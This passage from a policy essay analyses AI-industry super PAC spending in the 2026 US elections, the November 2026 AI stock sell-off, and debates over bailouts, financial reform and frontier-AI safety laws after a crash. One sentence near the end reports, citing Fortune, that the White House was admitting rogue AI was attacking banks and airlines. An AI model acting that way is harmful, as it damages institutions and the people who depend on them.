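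Researchers worried about regulatory capture before the super PACs appeared. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals far ahead of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems officials discuss, as a channel of influence. Thirteen named advocacy, and ten the industry's influence over academic research. The study shows how experts thought influence worked, but it could not establish that industry influence had changed any policy.

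Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 elections, and argues that this drowns out ordinary voters. But the total includes Anthropic's money, so part of it paid for arguments in favour of regulation.

The failed attempts at preemption do not meet Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture because they did not change policy. New York's RAISE Act is a better candidate for capture. In late 2025 Think Big spent $118,350 in one week against the bill's author, Alex Bores, and Transformer reported soon afterwards that Governor Hochul was considering weakening the bill. She signed it after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The industry got the weaker bill it wanted, but Hochul may also have wanted companies to face similar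 duties in both states.

### The 2026 elections

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million in his favour, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

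Both sides got a poor return on their spending. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future's attacks made him well known. But Calvin was on Bores's side of the argument, and Public First's $15 million must also have helped to make Bores known. Asked about the result, Vlasto said Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

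After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on the whole cycle, most of it before November. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly on safe seats.

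Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its committees spent about $5 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network lost. The losers included candidates who favoured AI safety rules, so the national swing to the Democrats probably explains more of these losses than AI does. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

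Technology companies did better in California, where at least nine Democrats they backed won seats in the state legislature (Wolffe, 2026, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*). KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) adds that most of these victories were in safe Democratic districts. The real choice there is between Democrats, so a company can help a moderate beat a progressive without asking voters to change party. These wins may matter more to the AI industry than a few seats in Congress, because California writes many of the laws the industry dislikes.

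### What voters think

In a March 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These results don't measure support for particular safety laws, because someone may oppose a data centre over noise or electricity bills and have no opinion about frontier models.

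Candidates still saw an opportunity in promising to hold technology companies to account. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements on this theme, compared with only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and urged Democrats to keep campaigning on the issue, so it had reason to make the trend look strong. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thinks anger about data centres helped decide important races. Transformer disagrees in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judging that AI changed few votes outside some local contests and ballot measures.

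Crypto's advertisements could avoid the subject of crypto because most voters did not care about it. Carson, of Public First, told NOTUS early in 2026 that this would not work for AI because everyone already has a view on it. His prediction fits Culpepper's argument that business loses influence when the public pays attention. Moffatt and Vlasto instead attributed the opposition to "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and keep American workers from its benefits.

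Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concluded that the Democratic victory had upended Republican plans to override state AI and privacy laws. From January 2027 a national law will need Democratic support in both chambers, and many of the new members campaigned against technology companies. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

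## Would AI companies keep their influence after a crash?

### The sell-off of November 2026

Investors had been selling AI shares since mid-October 2026, and the Democrats' victory in the November 3 elections increased the selling. That week the Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards technology companies, fell 5.5% in a single day. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) attributes the drop to fears that Democratic governors and members of Congress would slow the construction of data centres. Unlike in most of the older industries, where politicians reacted to a crash, investors here reacted to an election, so part of the fall may reflect how much influence they thought the AI industry had already lost.

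In the week ending November 20, the Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nasdaq companies lost over $4 trillion in value, and blames the cost of borrowing more than the technology. The US government was paying nearly 5% interest on new ten-year bonds, and the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Its shares still fell 23% that week, partly because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. The board reinstated him the following Monday.

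Anthropic went public in the middle of this, on November 19. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The next day the shares fell 8% as the rest of the market also fell, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026).

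Prices then partly recovered. The following week was the best since April 2025 for the S&P 500, a broad index of large US companies, and Anthropic's shares climbed back above $83, according to ChinaTechNews's *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,800 on December 1 (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026)). By December 4 it had fallen to 24,187, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)).

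The current crash is only a few weeks old and has not yet proved lasting. At the lowest point, the Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest companies, had fallen by almost 20%, the threshold for what investors call a bear market. After the crash of 2000, the Nasdaq took 15 years to recover.

AI capabilities can also keep improving after share prices fall. Nvidia and Amazon both announced new models on December 1. A trained model works just as well after its developer's shares fall, and the chips already in data centres can train the next one. A crash would slow progress if it lasted long enough to stop developers paying for more computing power.

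### Who would run out of money

Ramzanali adds up the 2026 investment plans of five hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) and gets between $680 billion and $715 billion, compared with $127 billion in 2021. Not all of this is for AI, but most of the growth is. At the middle of the range,

$700 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $80 million an hour

AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 election cycle, about as much as hyperscalers invest in one hour. The Campaign Legal Center's broader count of gifts from AI companies, executives and investors is over $180 million, or about two and a quarter hours of that investment. Meta's third-quarter lobbying, at $5.9 million, equals less than five minutes of it. If the five hyperscalers halved their investment, $180 million would still be only 0.05% of it, so they could still afford political spending after a crash.

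The hyperscalers have less spare cash than they used to. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) found most of them were spending more on operations and investment in 2026 than their businesses brought in. They could reverse this by building less. A company that has $100 billion left after operating costs and invests $120 billion has to find another $20 billion, but if it invested only $80 billion, it would have $20 billion to spare.

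Existing contracts limit how quickly AI companies can cut spending. A hyperscaler often promises to rent a data centre for many years once another company has built it, and the owner borrows against that promise. US accounting rules do not count the lease as debt until the building is in use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion of commitments that eight technology companies do not show as debt. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. Meta has a similar arrangement for its $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the venture, which keeps the full debt off Meta's accounts.

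Model developers are in a weaker position because they depend more on outside investors. At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Ramzanali cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the whole industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify its planned investment. In early 2026, OpenAI expected to spend more than it took in until 2030. Anthropic, by contrast, had $81.3 billion from its share sale as other companies' share prices were falling.

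The companies most likely to fail are the "neoclouds", which buy AI chips with borrowed money and rent out the computing power. By Ramzanali's figures, CoreWeave, the best known, had $14 billion of debt and $5 billion of revenue in 2025, with nearly a third of the debt due in 2026. Its shares fell 12% on December 4, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The neoclouds resemble the telecom carriers that went bankrupt after 2000. Their failure would probably not reduce the industry's influence much, because they supply little of its political money. Hyperscalers could buy their data centres cheaply, much as the regional telephone companies bought their challengers.

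### The donors' fortunes

Leading the Future, the campaign network that wants light national rules, depends less on company cash because four people gave about 93% of its super PACs' money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz donated to crypto's super PAC after the crash of 2022, and their firm earns fees on money it has already raised. The fortune of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, depends more directly on one company. OpenAI is preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). A long crash could postpone the listing and leave him with shares that are hard to sell.

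A donor who has $1 billion in AI shares and gives $25 million is giving 2.5% of their value. If the shares fell by 80%, as the Nasdaq did after 2000, the same gift would be 12.5% of what remained. The donor could still afford it but would have more reason to ask what it achieved, and the results of the 2026 elections were poor. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has merged with the AI developer xAI, said in November that he regretted spending nearly $500 million on those elections, ABC News reported. The AI groups' totals do not include his spending.

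A crash would probably hurt the other side's donors less. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First, the network that supports stronger safety rules, was about 0.025% of what it raised in its share sale. But Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may object to political spending when the share price is low.

### Lobbyists, towns and the argument about China

Kerr and colleagues' findings suggest that companies that already have lobbyists would mostly keep them unless they went bankrupt. But many of the clients paying for AI lobbying in early 2026 were new to it, and the start-ups among them might close or stop lobbying. The remaining lobby would be smaller and would mainly represent the hyperscalers.

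AI companies would get less local support from their data centres than railway companies got from their lines. A railway employed people in every town on its route, and passengers used it. Ramzanali points out that a data centre in Missouri needs to create only 10 jobs and invest $25 million to avoid all state and local sales taxes. Around forty states offer such tax breaks, and politicians in Georgia, Virginia, Ohio and Illinois had proposed cutting theirs before prices fell. A town that already has a data centre would want someone to keep running it and paying local taxes, but would have no reason to care who owns it. Customers of the electric utilities were in the same position in 1935, and the holding companies lost the political fight.

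Unfinished data centres might give AI companies stronger allies. Construction unions would lose jobs, and local officials might have spent money on roads or water expecting tax revenue. Both could lobby for a government rescue even if they had never cared about AI policy. The voters who rejected data centres in November would be against them, and might be relieved to see construction stop.

Arguments about national security depend least on share prices. Companies tell officials that if they build less, or face strict rules, China will take the lead, and a crash would make that warning easier to believe. Government agencies that already use a developer's models would also have a practical reason to keep the developer in business. But the warning is less convincing from an industry that sells to China or fails to stop others from doing so, and on December 3 senators questioned Huang about how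 some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up there.

### The case for and against a rescue

The industry's debts might give it its strongest case for government help. Many data centres are funded by "private credit", loans that investment firms make outside the banking system, and much of that money comes from pension funds, insurers and retirement accounts. If the borrowers defaulted, ordinary savers would share the losses. Ramzanali also cites an estimate that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 could destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth.

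One data centre shows how financial trouble at one AI company could spread to others. Two smaller companies, Hut 8 and Fluidstack, are building the $8 billion site for Anthropic. J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs arranged the financing, and Google guaranteed it. Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power. If Anthropic could not pay its rent, Google would have to honour the guarantee, and it would also lose a customer and part of the value of its investment.

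Central bankers share the concern about a crash but reject the gloomiest forecasts. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that European banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could still be hurt through their links with investment funds and other lenders. According to Croucher, it also found that hyperscalers' earnings had so far kept pace with expectations. A rescue would be easier to justify if the damage reached ordinary lending than if only shareholders lost money.

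In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer said she hoped the federal government might guarantee financing for data centres and chips. OpenAI withdrew the remark, and the White House rejected the idea. But J.P. Morgan analysts forecast a $1.4 trillion gap in funding for AI investment that other lenders could not fill, and labelled it a need for "Alternative Capital/Government". An executive order Trump signed in 2025 already encourages agencies to support data centres with loans, guarantees and tax incentives, so some help might not need a vote in Congress.

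Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies, their technology suppliers or the financial firms that lent to them. He wants public money to go to unemployed workers and to programmes that keep the wider economy going. He argues that complicated financing already moves risk from companies to the rest of society, and that a bailout would complete that transfer. If Congress did rescue a company, he thinks the public should get something of equal value in return, such as shares.

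Defenders of a rescue can reply that the government cannot always protect savers without rescuing the companies. In 2008 officials rescued banks because they feared what the banks' failure would do to everyone else. The rescued banks then lobbied to weaken the rules that followed. Rescuing AI companies could preserve their influence in the same way. The government would also have the most power over them during a rescue, since a company that needs a loan guarantee within days can hardly refuse the terms. Those terms could include safety testing, but only if officials thought to ask for it.

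### The argument that influence would survive

The most direct argument that AI companies would keep their influence is crypto's return after 2022. One part of that argument, that companies would still have money to spend on politics after a crash, is stronger for AI than it was for crypto. Coinbase gave most heavily to Fairshake, crypto's super PAC, only after prices had recovered, while Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta earn profits from software, advertising and shopping that would continue even if AI subscriptions stopped selling.

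The claim that public attention would fade is weaker. Most voters never cared about crypto, but many already oppose data centres near their homes. Croucher cites research showing that data centres raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. Households would still get those bills every month after a crash. But a crash could also help the industry, because fewer new data centres would mean fewer local disputes.

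Supporters of this view also assume that the industry has political influence to regain. Crypto recovered largely because a new president replaced hostile regulators with friendly ones. AI companies already have a mostly friendly president, and they still failed to get a national law overriding state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so a recovery in prices alone would not restore the conditions of 2025.

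The AI industry's power to delay and weaken laws and regulations seems most likely to survive a crash. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and companies with permanent staff in Washington can try to influence the details of agency rules after the public has lost interest. The industry's power to win new laws looks much more doubtful, since it had little of that power when prices were high.

### The argument that a crash would open the way to reform

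Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (March 2026) argues that a crash would make Congress willing to pass reforms it would otherwise refuse. It distinguishes a crash that stays mostly within the technology industry, as in 2000, from one that spreads through lenders to the whole economy, as in 2008. Ramzanali thinks the second kind is possible because the investment is large and the debt is complex.

He takes his main lesson from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress put together quickly after 2008. In his view, it left the largest banks bigger than before, and the government still rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in 2023, though officials had not listed the bank as critical. He concludes that lawmakers should debate bold measures before the crisis. Romano proposes sunset clauses as a different remedy for hasty legislation.

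His proposals vary in how closely they relate to a crash.

| Proposal | How it would work | Connection to a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ban circular equity deals | Chip and cloud companies could not buy shares in customers who then spend the money on their products | Direct, and he would ban them only if they helped cause the crash |
| Disclose data-centre debt | Companies would have to reveal who is lending and could no longer keep such debts out of their accounts | Direct |
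| End state and local subsidies | Congress would stop states from competing with tax breaks | Direct, if subsidies led to overbuilding |
| Prosecute fraud | The Justice Department would use existing law | Depends on finding fraud |
| Create a public cloud | Governments would buy bankrupt data centres cheaply and provide computing power to researchers | Direct |
| Support workers | Wider unemployment insurance and a government programme to hire people with digital skills | Direct, if many people lost jobs |
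| Separate software from hardware | AI developers could not own data centres, cloud services or chip businesses | Partial, since the aim is to stop losses spreading |
| Regulate AI like a utility | A new agency would enforce equal treatment of customers | Weak |
| Ban tracking for advertising, prices and wages | Companies would lose a source of income | Indirect, because he expects companies short of money to track people more |

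The separation rule would change the industry most. It would require Alphabet to sell its cloud business, Microsoft to split off Azure, and Nvidia to sell its stakes in AI developers. Ramzanali models it on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking.

Critics might dispute his premise that revenue is far too low for the investment. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025 and had reached a rate of $50 billion a year by November 2026. If growth resumes, some of the spending that looked reckless in March may pay off. Investors would reply that revenue has been flat since September while borrowing costs have risen.

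A second objection is that Congress did not use the internet crash to reform the internet industry. Many of Ramzanali's proposals, such as the ban on targeted advertising, are older ideas that a crash would make easier to pass. Romano objects to crisis laws for this reason. Ramzanali could answer that the law against the utility holding companies also drew on work begun before the 1929 crash.

The most serious obstacle is that the companies he would break up are the ones a crash would hurt least. They would have the money and a shared reason to fight. An effort like Roosevelt's against the utilities is unlikely under Trump, so the parts of the programme that need a new law may have to wait until 2029, and public anger may have faded by then. Disclosure rules are more realistic because banks, pension funds and other investors would benefit from them too.

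### The argument that a crash would hurt safety rules

The least familiar argument is about the people who want AI regulated. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, written in 2025 after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, warned that AI safety advocates had more to lose from a crash than they realised. His argument has four steps:

1. AI shares can crash while AI keeps improving.
2. Policymakers would nevertheless take a crash as evidence that experts had exaggerated.
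3. Safety advocates have built their credibility on predicting faster progress than most people expected.
4. Rules against catastrophic risks are hard to justify to anyone who doubts that AI will soon become far more capable.

If all four hold, a crash would weaken support for safety rules without reducing the danger.

Leicht supports the first step by observing that nobody can invest directly in AI becoming important, only in chips, buildings and particular companies, and that many of these bets conflict. For example, some investors bet that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, while others bet that every country will build its own data centres. They cannot both be right, so some investors will lose money even if AI succeeds. He also thought that AI shares depended on political support, and that a small loss of enthusiasm in Washington could therefore set off a larger fall in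 prices. The Nasdaq's drop after the midterm elections fits this well.

There is little evidence for the second step so far. Leicht reported in 2025 that policymakers were already asking whether GPT-5 was a failure. But in early December 2026, after more than a month of falling prices, Congress still had before it three major proposals on frontier AI. A few weeks of losses cannot show how politicians would react to several years of them.

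Leicht himself says that AI companies' credibility is even more exposed than that of safety advocates, because the companies made the most optimistic predictions to the largest audiences. A crash would therefore also damage their claims about jobs, growth and competition with China. It is hard to predict which side would lose more. Companies can also influence policy through money and contracts, while safety advocates have little except their reputation.

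The fourth step has held up worst. When Leicht wrote, he thought safety policy was "already hanging on by a thread", but California and New York have since enacted their laws on frontier models. Legislators can support requiring companies to publish safety plans and report incidents without believing that superintelligence is near. Advocates can also use evidence from present events, which a crash would discredit less than it would discredit forecasts. Fortune reported on November 17 that the White House was starting to admit that rogue AI was attacking banks and airlines.

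Leicht's prediction about populism was more accurate, although it came true before any lasting crash. He expected a burst bubble to make it politically safer to campaign against AI while dismissing serious claims about its effects. Candidates ran against data centres and technology companies in 2026, while share prices were still high. But many Democrats oppose data centres and also support safety tests.

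Leicht advised advocates to do very little in a crash, since every public appearance would remind people of their old predictions. Ramzanali instead advises reformers to have their bills ready when Congress wants to act. Leicht's approach would protect reputations but could leave safety out of whatever law Congress wrote during the crisis. Staying quiet makes more sense for people who predicted particular dates or market values than for those whose case rests on tests and incidents.

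### Financial rules and safety rules

None of Ramzanali's proposals would require developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. His proposed regulator would deal with privacy, competition and transparency. Adopting his whole programme could therefore leave safety rules unchanged.

History also suggests that a crash in AI shares would mainly lead to financial rules, as the internet and crypto crashes did. Strict railway safety laws followed accidents and campaigns rather than financial crashes. The closest AI equivalent to those railway accidents would be a serious accident or attack that the public could trace to a model.

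An AI financial law would probably start with the commitments that companies do not show as debt. Fraud would make such a law more likely. Ramzanali wrote in March that there was no evidence of criminal fraud in the industry. But in November investors reacted to reports that regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting, and by early December the company was expected to miss the deadline for its quarterly report. This news does not establish wrongdoing, but the WorldCom case showed how quickly news of fraud can change votes in Congress.

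Safety rules could still become law as part of a financial package. Congress often adds unrelated measures to must-pass bills, and the three frontier AI proposals already have sponsors and draft text. Their chances would depend on whether a sponsor was willing to delay a rescue or a budget to get them included.

Companies that were cutting costs would probably fight some safety rules harder than others. If testing and reporting cost a developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for OpenAI, which has revenue of $50 billion, but about 10% for a company just above the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Smaller developers would have more reason to object, while the largest, which do most of the political spending, could easily afford the rules.

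Rules that delay a release could cost far more. If a new model would add $5 billion a year in revenue, a 30-day wait for government approval costs

$5 billion × 30 / 365 ≈ $411 million

or about eight times the assumed cost of a year's testing. A company trying to reassure its lenders would find the delay even more painful. Developers would therefore probably concentrate on bills that require approval before release, such as the MONITOR Act, and accept reporting duties more readily.

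AI companies might also ask for more time to comply with regulations instead of asking for repeal, as American railroads successfully did after the Panic of 1893. The long lead time in the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the federal proposals, would give them plenty of opportunity to ask.

A crash would also affect safety work that no law requires. Ramzanali expects that companies under pressure will cut research that does not bring in money quickly, which often includes safety research. But less money for new models could reduce the pressure to rush their release. Companies that had kept up their testing might support a law requiring rivals to do the same.

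### What to look for by the end of 2028

The clearest early evidence will be new donations. Fairshake's 2026 spending showed little about how donors behave after a crash, because the group had raised much of the money before prices fell. Leading the Future has far less in reserve, so if AI prices stay low, its 2027 reports will quickly show whether its donors are still willing to give.

| Observation while AI prices remain low | What it would support |
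|---|---|
| The network's main donors give about as much as in 2025–26 | Influence survives |
| Congress overrides state AI laws, or states weaken them | Influence survives |
| The government rescues AI companies without conditions | Influence survives |
| Congress requires disclosure of hidden debts or limits circular deals | A crash opens the way to reform |
| The government takes shares in the companies it rescues | A crash opens the way to reform |
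| Sponsors drop safety bills and say that AI was overhyped, while models keep improving | A crash hurts safety rules |
| Legislators pass testing duties and cite incidents instead of forecasts | Evidence against Leicht's argument |

A law on hidden debts would support Ramzanali's general claim but reveal little about safety. Congress might also pass a safety law after an accident unrelated to share prices, and that law would not support the claim. If an accident and a crash came in the same year, their effects would be very hard to separate.

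The lack of a new federal law would also be weak evidence for any of the three arguments, because Trump can veto bills throughout this period. State legislatures offer a better test. They passed the existing laws on frontier models, they meet regularly, and a president cannot veto their bills. If California and New York kept or tightened their reporting requirements through two years of low prices, it would be hard to argue that a crash had discredited the case for safety rules.
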